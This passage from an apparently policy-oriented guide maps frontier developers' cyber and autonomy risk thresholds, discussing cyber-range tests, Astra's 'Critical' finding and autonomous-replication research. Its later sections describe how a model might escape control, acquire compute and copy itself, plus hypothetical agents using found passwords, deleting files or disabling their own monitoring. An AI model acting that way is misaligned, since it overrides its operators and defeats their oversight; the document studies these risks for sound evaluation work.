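| OpenAI, "High" | The model, on the narrow reading | Reasonably hardened, for whole operations | Complete operations, or find and exploit flaws | Not stated |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets | Develop zero-day exploits, or complete novel attacks | Not stated |
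| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Not stated | Not stated | Give uplift with high-impact attacks | "severe" |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | The model | Company-sized network with best-practice protection | Complete the operation | Not stated |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | The model | Popular, well-secured software | Find and reliably exploit flaws | Not stated |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Not stated | People and companies | Enable large-scale fraud | Widespread economic damage |
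| Amazon | A moderately skilled person | Not stated | Help find new flaws and automate their exploitation | Not stated |
| Microsoft, "High" | A person of low to medium skill | Includes critical infrastructure | Help create and conduct attacks | Highly disruptive or destructive |
| Microsoft, "Critical" | A low-skilled person, or a well-resourced expert | Hardened, for the expert | Help exploit major flaws, or enable novel attacks | Not stated |

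The first column separates helping a human attacker from attacking without one. If a model coaches a student through a destructive attack using known flaws, and the student does every step by hand, the case could count towards Microsoft's "High". It wouldn't count under Meta's Cyber 1, which requires automation, or under California's cyberattack clause, which excludes coaching. But if a model can complete an intrusion alone, a beginner with access to the model and its tools only has to start the attack, so evidence of autonomous attack is usually also evidence of uplift.

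Most definitions leave out skilled attackers, though Microsoft's "Critical" is an exception. The Forum notes that frameworks generally focus on people with little training, although well-resourced professional groups may be able to do the most damage. It is also unsettled whether to count uplift per attacker or in total. If a model raised each beginner's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, few people would call the change significant for any one of them, but 10,000 beginners trying would mean about ten more successful attacks.

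The strength of the target matters because many organisations aren't well protected. A model that can break into a small clinic with outdated software, but not into a well-run company network, hasn't met OpenAI's first route to "High" or Meta's Cyber 1. The hospital group from the earlier examples may still care a great deal about such a model, and should set its own lower trigger. Even where companies specify strong protection, the Forum finds little agreement on what counts as best practice. A test report should therefore give the date and state which updates the target had, how users logged in, and whether anyone was watching for intruders.

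Finding a flaw and completing an operation are separate abilities. A model might discover unknown flaws in a popular browser and write exploits for them, yet lose track of a plan with many steps. That model could meet OpenAI's second route to "High", but not Meta's Cyber 1. Another model might complete an intrusion using only known flaws and stolen passwords, which could meet Cyber 1 but not Amazon's threshold, which requires new vulnerabilities. Meta's Cyber 2 requires the model to exploit flaws before defenders can repair them, so the same model could stop meeting it as defenders get faster.

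The definitions differ most on which harms they cover. A model could cause the damage described in Meta's Cyber 3 without a break-in, by keeping up thousands of convincing conversations with fraud victims. An in-house category limited to hacking doesn't cover this. Microsoft names critical infrastructure, where an attack may injure people, and Google DeepMind refers to severe harm, which could presumably be physical or financial. An organisation should have separate rows for fraud, financial loss from break-ins and attacks on infrastructure, because a result for one is weak evidence about the other two.

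### Defensive work and the category "malware"

Attackers and defenders need the same skills. Someone who wants to repair a flaw first has to find it, and often has to build a working exploit to prove it is serious. Companies pay testers to break into their networks and find weaknesses to fix, and analysts take malicious code apart to learn what an infection did. A model needs to be able to help with some of this work to be of much use to a security team, but that ability may also make it useful to a criminal.

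A blanket restriction therefore falls heavily on defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them have met high refusal rates across frontier models. Suppose a model receives 1,000 similarly worded requests for a working exploit for a known flaw, 980 from authorised testers and 20 from criminals. Refusing every request would stop the criminals but also block the testers, while answering every request would help both groups. A filter that reads only the text can't do much better, so the supplier needs to know who is asking, which system they want to test and whether its owner has agreed.

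OpenAI gives approved defenders more access through a programme called Daybreak. Its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, includes GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level cyber guardrails that apply to other users. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends this tier to most defenders, for work such as code review, malware analysis and checking repairs. Daybreak Red gives access to specially trained models, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber, for authorised vulnerability research and exploit testing. As with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, an approved user and a member of the public may be using the same underlying model with different safeguards.

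An in-house category called "malware" overlaps with the published thresholds but doesn't match them. Suppose a company that looks after small firms' networks defines it as "any request to write, analyse or run malicious code". This includes a defender's question about a captured virus, which no published threshold was written to cover. It leaves out finding an unknown flaw in a browser and moving through a network with stolen passwords, which matter for most of the thresholds. Even a malware filter with a perfect record therefore gives no evidence about whether the model has reached "High". The company would do better to split the category by task.

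| Task | Defensive use | Criminal use | Closest published wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing malicious code | Learning what an infection did | Learning to imitate it | None |
| Writing malicious code | Testing detection in an isolated laboratory | Building a tool for an attack | Microsoft, "High", which gives complex malware as an example |
| Finding unknown flaws | Repairing them | Keeping them for later use | Amazon; Meta, Cyber 2; OpenAI, both levels |
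| Developing exploits | Proving that a flaw is serious | Breaking in | Amazon; Meta, Cyber 2; OpenAI, both levels |
| Completing an intrusion | An authorised test of a network | A real break-in | Meta, Cyber 1; OpenAI, both levels |
| Deceiving people | Training staff to recognise phishing | Fraud | Meta, Cyber 3; Microsoft, "Medium" |

The company should also keep its capability test separate from its access rule. The test shows whether the model can do the task, regardless of who is asking. The access rule determines which staff may use the ability, and for which systems. A single rule against "malware" mixes the two, so it blocks the company's analysts and doesn't measure what the model can do.

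### What the Frontier Model Forum recommends

The Forum's report starts with threat modelling. It advises developers to divide an attack into its usual stages, state which attackers and targets they assume, and find the bottlenecks where an attacker would most need help. It also advises them to aim their tests and safeguards at these bottlenecks and revise the threat model as attackers change their methods. After an initial filter based on training computation, the Forum suggests comparing the model with a reference model to see whether its general ability has changed materially.

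It recommends that developers base a threshold decision on several kinds of evidence, since one test rarely settles the matter. They should check whether the model does any of the following tasks significantly better than other available resources:

- helping to plan an attack;
- discovering a new zero-day exploit, alone or with a person;
- developing complex malware, alone or with a person;
- gaining wider access inside a system, alone or with a person;
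- attacking a hardened target without human help.

The report also describes the available tests, and each suits some definitions better than others. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model solves a hacking puzzle in an isolated environment. This can provide evidence that the model can find and exploit flaws, but it may have seen published solutions during training. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out many steps, so it fits definitions that require a complete operation, such as Meta's Cyber 1. Amazon's and Microsoft's thresholds concern help to a person, so the most direct test for them is a controlled trial like those described earlier for biology. A high score by a model working alone is only indirect evidence that it meets these thresholds. Red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model freely, can uncover behaviour that a fixed test misses.

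Developers often test a model before adding safeguards, to measure its full ability; after adding them, to see how much they reduce harmful use; and close to release, in case later training has changed the model. Only the first result is directly relevant to a capability threshold. A buyer who receives a single figure should ask which test it came from.

For safeguards, the Forum describes a layered approach without prescribing a particular combination. Each layer has weaknesses, which the report sets out frankly.

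| Safeguard | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Further training can undo it, and the underlying ability remains |
| Filters on requests and answers | A user can split a task into harmless-looking parts or spread it over several accounts |
| Monitoring use over time | Human review is slow, and normal research can look suspicious |
| Access for vetted users | People can fake credentials, and small organisations may fail the vetting |
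| Removing dangerous knowledge from the model | Still largely experimental |

The Forum advises developers to test safeguards separately and together, on systems as deployed, and to keep checking them after release. Its advice on thresholds leaves open how much evidence is enough and how much uplift is "significant". It suggests that the industry seek consensus on the meaning of "significant" and of "state of the art" security. Since the Forum speaks for the developers, they probably don't have a shared answer.

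### The UK's simulated network attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the clearest results on complete operations, using cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs in April 2026. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in May a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model finished 6 of 10 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed 3 of 10 runs of "Cooling Tower", a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before.

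With so few runs, the gap between 3 and 6 could be partly luck. A small improvement in the model could also produce it. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, a model would need to succeed at about 96.3% of them to finish three runs in ten, and at about 98.4% to finish six. An in-house test that scored each step separately might show almost no difference between two such models.

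A 30% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts are independent, five of them give an 83% chance of at least one success. But on a real network, the first failure might alert the defenders, who could then shut the attacker out. The Forum notes that cyber ranges often contain no defenders, and AISI cautions that its evidence doesn't show how the models would perform against defended company systems. The simulations also start with the model already inside the network, so they don't test whether it could get in.

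| Published threshold | What the simulations contribute | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High", whole operations | Strong evidence of automating a long operation | Getting in; proof that the target was reasonably hardened |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Evidence of compromising a company network | Getting in; best-practice protection |
| Microsoft, "High" | "Cooling Tower" concerns the right kind of target | A measure of how much the model helps a person |
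| OpenAI, "Critical", novel attacks | Some evidence of sustained, independent work | A novel strategy and a hardened target |
| OpenAI, "Critical", exploits; Meta, Cyber 2; Amazon | Little | New flaws in real software |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Evidence of one input to the estimate | The expected harm |

The "Last Ones" results therefore bear most closely on OpenAI's "High" and Meta's Cyber 1. Either model's successes would support treating "High" as reached, particularly under a rule that allows precautionary designation, but they can't show that a model has reached "Critical". A failure wouldn't have shown that a model was below "High" either, as in the earlier example of the bank's network.

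AISI also measures the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. In February, it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend. Both succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's narrower test suite, even with a cap on how much text they could process. Once models solve every task in a suite, it can no longer measure the limit of their ability. An organisation that builds its own test from public exercises is likely to have the same problem, probably sooner.

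### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI had treated models as "High" in cybersecurity since February 2026. In July, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed all three GPT-5.6 models at that level. The next model, Astra, was the first for which "Critical" was a possible classification.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. It based this on a few days of internal evaluations and expert judgement, but published no scores and didn't say which of the two routes to "Critical" was in question. As a precaution, it isolated Astra's test environments, restricted the model's network access, strengthened the protection of its weights, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

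This was in effect a precautionary designation, although OpenAI hadn't yet given Astra the label. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the precaution was still keeping a significant number of Astra workloads on hold. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the model use it checked. A smaller organisation that adopts OpenAI's wording probably doesn't have the resources for the same response, so it should decide in advance what it would do in the weeks between saying it "cannot rule out" a capability and reaching a finding.

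The finding came on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states the company's belief that Astra meets the "Critical" threshold, and this time OpenAI described its evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits from known vulnerabilities. OpenAI was concerned that the model had seen the material before.
- It therefore built a newer set of 20 serious vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities.
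- In assessments led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

The first result has little bearing on "Critical", which requires zero-day exploits. The expert assessments match the definition much more closely, but the published details don't show that every part of it was met. The definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI described two. It also requires exploits of all severity levels and no human intervention, whereas OpenAI's summary refers to finding and exploiting flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", which is a looser condition. OpenAI may well have further evidence that it can't publish safely. A mapping should still record "reached, according to OpenAI" and keep the original definition beside the summary, because the summary alone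 gives an easier threshold than the framework does.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite the finding because it judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, describes the model as the most capable the company had broadly deployed. However, OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow, and warned that its checks might sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

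In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra itself refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, before any filter or monitoring, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure a safeguard, not the model's capability. If a bank saw the general version of Astra refuse every hacking request and recorded it as "below High", it would be wrong by two levels. OpenAI ran its published capability tests with Daybreak Blue access, so a customer on the default settings can't expect to reproduce them. A mapping should name the access tier next to the model.

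OpenAI also treated the model itself as a possible source of harm, because a model with these abilities might take unauthorised action even if no user is malicious. It therefore added monitoring that can stop a task while it is running.

In November, OpenAI released a second model at the same level, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected Daybreak Red customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. This is more public evidence of scale than OpenAI gave for Astra, but it again covers only two software projects, and researchers took part. The makers of Firefox have begun to release fixes, so findings that support the "Critical" rating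 are also being used for defence.

### Which OpenAI framework applies

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would develop the Preparedness Framework further, to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment and to better account for what future models can do and where they operate. It doesn't appear to have published a new version by the start of December, so version 2 remains the text to map to. Two later OpenAI publications are easy to mistake for a replacement. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) offers initial guidelines for documenting safety before a training run continues, and mentions that OpenAI is working on a framework to codify them. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) explains the safeguards OpenAI uses during research, internal use and public release.

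OpenAI also has a separate legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its published framework under California's law and summarises its safety framework for the EU Code. It partly overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, but an organisation whose contract refers to either law should map to the governance document. An organisation that relies on the "Critical" finding for Astra should map to version 2 of the Preparedness Framework and check for a successor before each review.

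## Autonomous replication: how the definitions differ and what replaced them

In 2023, autonomous replication was one of the main dangers that frontier developers wrote thresholds for. Anthropic's current policy, version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3 of Google DeepMind's have no threshold for it. All three now have thresholds for automated AI research, and two also have one for models that could sabotage their developer or undermine its oversight. An organisation with an in-house category called "self-replication" or "autonomy" therefore has little to map it to, and the published threshold with the most similar name usually covers something else.

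### How the threshold disappeared

The original worry was that a model might escape its developer's computers, obtain enough money to rent others, and keep copies of itself running where nobody could switch them off. ARC Evals, which later became METR, developed some of the first tests for this. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment and colleagues called the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation", where adaptation means coping with obstacles that nobody prepared the system for. Their agents, language models connected to tools, completed only the easiest of 12 tasks.

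Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, made early signs of autonomous replication one of the triggers for its ASL-3 safeguards. A model reached the trigger if it succeeded at half of a list of test tasks. Anthropic noted that passing showed only a limited risk, because the tasks measured what a model could do if nobody tried to stop it.

In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" because it had concluded that the ability at that level did not warrant stricter safeguards. A model reached the checkpoint if it could independently complete a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards sooner.

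The checkpoint also measured a different ability. A model needs software engineering skill to replicate, but a good coding assistant could reach the checkpoint without being able to obtain money or rent a server. Anthropic's reason for the change concerned the modest ability that the 2023 tasks measured, and did not imply that a much stronger ability to replicate would be harmless. Even so, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research rather than a higher one for replication.

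Anthropic has since dropped the checkpoint too, and none of the four thresholds in version 3.4 of its policy mentions replication. Anthropic still uses the word "autonomy" in its reports, but with other meanings. Its August 2026 risk report uses "Autonomy threat model 1" for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the "Autonomy evaluations" in its system card for Mythos 5.1 concern AI research. A customer who reads in either document that autonomy risk is low therefore learns nothing specific about replication.

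Google DeepMind made a similar change. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had an autonomy level for a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain additional copies of itself on rented hardware. Version 2, from February 2025, dropped this level and introduced two levels of "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the lower level if it understands its situation and can get round basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. At the higher level, the company can't rule this out even when it monitors the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. Version 3 kept both levels.

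OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, put replication in a broad category called "model autonomy", together with self-improvement and a model's ability to copy itself out of the company's systems. Version 2, from April 2025, split up that category. Self-improvement became one of three tracked categories, which have thresholds. Autonomous replication became one of the research categories, which have no thresholds and also include nuclear and radiological risk. The replication category covers a model surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and gathering resources in ways that add up to severe harm, but excludes harm that depends on abilities in the tracked categories, such as cyberattack.

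By December 2025, few policies still treated autonomous replication as a separate threat. Of the twelve in METR's comparison, only Magic's names it among its threat models. Magic, a small developer of coding models, describes "illustrative" capability levels for it. METR lists loss of control as a threat model for two other developers, Naver and xAI.

There is a reasonable case for the change, because a copied model can do little damage unless it is a strong one. Even then, the danger comes mainly from what the copy does next, such as attacking a network, and developers have other thresholds for that. OpenAI's decision to leave out harm from abilities it tracks fits this argument.

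If a model replicates itself onto computers that neither the developer nor its customer controls, filters, monitoring and withdrawal of access have no effect on that copy. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) found no decisive barrier to such copies reaching large numbers once models could reliably obtain money and computing power. An organisation that gives AI agents access to payment cards or cloud accounts therefore has good reason to keep an in-house category for replication, even without a published threshold to match.

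### Four meanings of one heading

Developers and regulators now use "autonomy" and "loss of control" for at least four different things. Suppose a firm has an AI agent that looks after its rented servers:

- **Ability to replicate:** the agent could, if someone told it to, obtain a computer and run a working copy of itself there without human help.
- **Ability to automate AI research:** the agent could do the work of the people who design and train AI models.
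- **Willingness to act outside instructions:** the agent does things that the firm hasn't allowed, such as using a password it finds in a file. This is a tendency, so testers measure how often it happens.
- **Escape from control:** the firm's staff can no longer monitor, correct or stop the agent. This is an outcome, and it doesn't require a copy to leave the building. An agent that disabled its own monitoring might achieve it on the firm's own server.

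Each of these can occur without the others. If the firm asks the agent to start five copies of itself to share a large job, the agent replicates but stays within its instructions and under control. If the agent deletes a customer's files to finish a task sooner, it acts outside its instructions, but it hasn't replicated and staff can still switch it off.

The table lists each of the main published texts under whichever of the four it fits best. The entries for Google DeepMind, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI are based on their 2025 frameworks, which the companies may have revised since.

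| Published text | Closest meaning | Where the match is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Magic, autonomous replication and adaptation | Ability to replicate | Illustrative levels only |
| OpenAI, autonomous replication | Ability to replicate | Research category without a threshold |
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Research automation | One route concerns the company's pace of progress |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, "High" and "Critical" | Research automation | "High" requires only strong assistance to researchers |
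| Google DeepMind, machine learning R&D | Research automation | Separate levels for acceleration and full automation |
| Amazon, automated AI R&D | Research automation | Concerns full automation |
| Microsoft, "advanced autonomy" | Research automation | Also covers other expert work |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI systems | Acting outside instructions | An obedient model can reach it |
| xAI, loss of control | Acting outside instructions | Measures dishonesty |
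| Google DeepMind, instrumental reasoning | Escape from control | Concerns the ability to undermine control |
| EU Code, loss of control | Escape from control | Names the other three as possible sources; sets no level |
| SB 53, evading control | Escape from control | Describes an incident; sets no capability level |

Anthropic's row on misaligned systems needs the most care. Besides the access to sensitive assets already mentioned, Anthropic requires that people rely heavily on the system and that it has a moderate ability to pursue goals by itself and conceal what it is doing. It must also be plausible that the system could carry out the sabotage "if directed toward this goal". The threshold concerns ability and opportunity, so a model that has never disobeyed anyone can still reach it, and an organisation would be wrong to record "threshold reached" as "the model disobeys". Willingness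 matters afterwards, when a developer can argue that the risk is low if it has evidence that the model doesn't deceive or sabotage its users.

The EU Code's "loss of control" is the broadest category. The Code's list of possible sources includes self-replication, misalignment, deception and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models. An in-house category for replication therefore covers only one of these sources, and an organisation that recorded the two categories as equivalent would leave the others untested.

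Microsoft defines "advanced autonomy" as a model's ability to complete expert-level tasks by itself, including AI research. An agent that could run an accounts department unsupervised might reach one of Microsoft's levels even if it had never trained a model and couldn't copy itself. An in-house category for automated research is therefore probably narrower than Microsoft's, depending on the level.

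### How researchers have tested replication

The most detailed public test of autonomous replication is *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025. *RepliBench* divides replication into four stages: obtaining resources, getting a copy of the model's weights, installing the copy on another computer, and keeping it running. It has 86 tasks in 20 families, and each task covers part of one stage in a controlled environment.

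Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models Black and colleagues tested. It had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine when given the hardest version of each family's task. The models did well at some parts, such as setting up rented computers, but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably. The researchers concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of replicating by themselves, although they were improving quickly.

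"At least once in ten attempts" is a lenient standard. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 6.7% of the time has a 50% chance of at least one success in ten. If it has that success rate at each of four stages, its chance of completing all four is about 1 in 50,000 with one attempt per stage and about 6% with ten. The danger a model poses therefore depends heavily on whether it can try again, and in real life a failed identity check or a blocked payment may end the attempt or alert someone.

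In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute reported that success on its replication tests had risen from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The increase shows that models had acquired many of the component skills, but a 60% success rate on separate tasks doesn't mean that a model would replicate in 60% of attempts. The tests took place in controlled settings, and the institute thought that a real attempt was still unlikely to succeed. The figures don't cover the models now on sale, so a mapping can cite them as evidence of the trend but not as a result for a 2026 model.

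*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, seemed to reach a much more alarming conclusion. Pan, Dai and colleagues tested agents built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (72 billion), and counted a trial as successful if the agent produced a separate, working copy of itself. The Llama agent succeeded in 50% of trials and the Qwen agent in 90%. In a larger study published in March 2025, the group reported success with 11 of 32 systems.

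These agents began with most of what RepliBench requires a model to obtain. The researchers gave each agent a computer that already held the weights and told it to replicate. The agent still had to work out how to start a second copy and handle errors, which was an achievement for models of that size. It didn't have to earn money, pass an identity check, take weights out of a protected system or hide from anyone.

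| | RepliBench | Pan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five leading models up to early 2025 | Two open-weight models of 2024 |
| What the model had to do | Separate tasks from four stages | Make one working copy |
| Weights | Getting a copy is one of the stages | Already available |
| Money and computers | Obtaining them is one of the stages | Supplied |
| Obstacles | Simulated identity checks and security | Mainly technical errors |
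| Keeping the copy running | A separate stage | Not required for long |
| Unit of success | Chance of one success in ten, by task family | Share of trials |

Qwen's 90% and the institute's 60% are therefore not directly comparable. The older, weaker model scored higher because its task was much easier. Both figures accurately describe what the researchers tested, but a newspaper or sales brochure could call either result "self-replication".

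Google DeepMind's 2024 level required a model to acquire resources and use them to sustain its copies, so the Fudan agents wouldn't have reached it. A model that passed tasks from all four RepliBench stages would have come much closer, if it could also do them in sequence. An organisation that tests for replication should therefore record what the agent had at the start, what it had to obtain, what obstacles it faced and how long the copy had to last, so that others can tell later which definition the result fits.

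The mapping also depends on who holds the weights. A firm that uses a supplier's model over the internet doesn't hold them, so its agent can't copy the model unless it breaks into the supplier's systems. The agent could still open new accounts and start more sessions with the same model, but the supplier could shut these down. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own servers is in the same position as the Fudan researchers, and copying the model is the easy stage of replication.

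### Why research automation is no substitute

Because several developers dropped replication and added AI research at about the same time, it is tempting to map an old replication category to the new threshold. The definitions don't support this. Anthropic considers its research threshold met in either of two situations:

- Its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
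- The pace of AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

"Dramatic acceleration" means that Anthropic observes or expects progress in its models' overall capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

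A footnote explains the doubling with an example. If a developer uses three times as much computation in a normal year and its methods become three times as efficient, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81, not 2 × 9 = 18. This is different from doubling each researcher's output, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

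This definition doesn't require a model to obtain money, rent a computer or run a copy of itself. A company could meet the threshold with models that never act independently. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the acceleration at Anthropic came mainly from AI assisting human researchers, who remained in charge.

Conversely, an agent can copy itself without being able to automate research. The Fudan agents did so using models from 2024 that couldn't have replaced a frontier laboratory's research staff, so they would have fallen well below a threshold for research automation.

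A model good enough to replace all of Anthropic's researchers could probably handle the technical steps of copying itself, since setting up and running models is part of their job. Getting through an identity check or keeping up an income isn't part of that job. Even if such a model could do these things too, that would cover only very capable models under the full-replacement route, and not weaker models that can replicate but can't do original research. In terms of the earlier rules, a replication category and Anthropic's research threshold therefore overlap at most, so a positive or negative result for one doesn't determine the result for the other.

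The safeguards differ for the same reason. For AI that speeds up research, Anthropic's plans focus on the developer's own work: unusually ambitious security research, logs of all critical development activity, and AI systems that search those logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. A firm worried that its agent might copy itself would benefit more from limiting the agent's spending, accounts and network access.

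### Anthropic's determination of November 2026

Anthropic announced in a document for investors that it had met its research threshold. On 10 November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, the company amended its registration statement, the filing that describes the offer (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). According to the amendment, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company drew this conclusion from its "overall rate of progress" and from the models it expects to build, and not from observing its current ones.

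One day earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Zinner, Anthropic says in the model's system card that it doesn't consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model doesn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers. This is compatible with the filing because the card assesses one model, while the filing concerns the pace of progress across models, including some that don't exist yet. The policy allows for this, since Anthropic may "observe or expect" the doubling.

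If expectations count, a developer can recognise an acceleration earlier than if it waits for benchmark scores, which become available only after the research that produced the model is finished. Zinner reports that Anthropic admitted in an earlier amendment that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and the filing doesn't state which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

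METR published two relevant documents on 5 November. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by then. Anthropic's report had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

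Anthropic's wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but uninformative, because it would have been equally true of a factor of 1.2. In the footnote's example, a factor of 1.97 would turn the ninefold yearly scaleup into one of about 76, compared with 81 for a full doubling. No one can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish the two. Even so, Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold in July. A calculated factor just below the limit is compatible with that view, especially as the threshold has other conditions.

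In a broader study using data up to October, METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. The range includes 2 but also values well below it, so the index doesn't establish whether the pace has doubled. METR's overall judgement, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that the pace was about twice the earlier one, with 1.3 or 3 times also possible. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI and saw no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. These findings bear on the threshold's other two conditions and support the view that Anthropic was at or near the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher whom thezvi also quotes, thought the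 evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed it.

The same study shows why the policy separates the pace of progress from productivity. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. The pace of progress had only about doubled. That estimate of productivity comes from informal polls and interviews, and people tend to judge their own productivity poorly. But even if the true figure were half as large, an organisation that had mapped its safeguards to "doubled productivity" would have recorded the threshold as met long before one that had mapped them to "doubled progress".

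METR (2026) had already questioned this kind of evidence in May, when it reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, which is how Anthropic now says it has met the threshold.

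Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show competitors how to go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

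Some of the missing evidence is about models Anthropic hasn't released. According to thezvi, adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A customer who compares only released models will tend to underestimate the acceleration.

Looking at one model at a time can mislead readers. In its September system card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1's ability to accelerate internal research was "in line with current trends", and rated the risk as low. Ten weeks later, the company declared the threshold met. The September statement may still have been correct, because a model can be in line with a trend that is getting steeper, but readers couldn't learn from it how steep the trend was.

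The place of publication matters for anyone who keeps a mapping up to date. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. An organisation that checked only for new policy versions and system cards would have seen version 3.4 unchanged and a negative finding for Mythos 5.2. It should add the company's securities filings to the linked documents in its reference record, and give the company and the model separate entries:

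Based on expected progress, Anthropic determined on 10 November 2026 that it had met its automated R&D threshold. It did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2 itself to have met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Neither finding concerns replication.

For most customers, the determination changes little about the product they use. A hospital group that licenses Claude, for example, doesn't carry out AI research, and it can't infer from the determination whether its own agents will stay within their permissions.

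### Serious unauthorised action without replication

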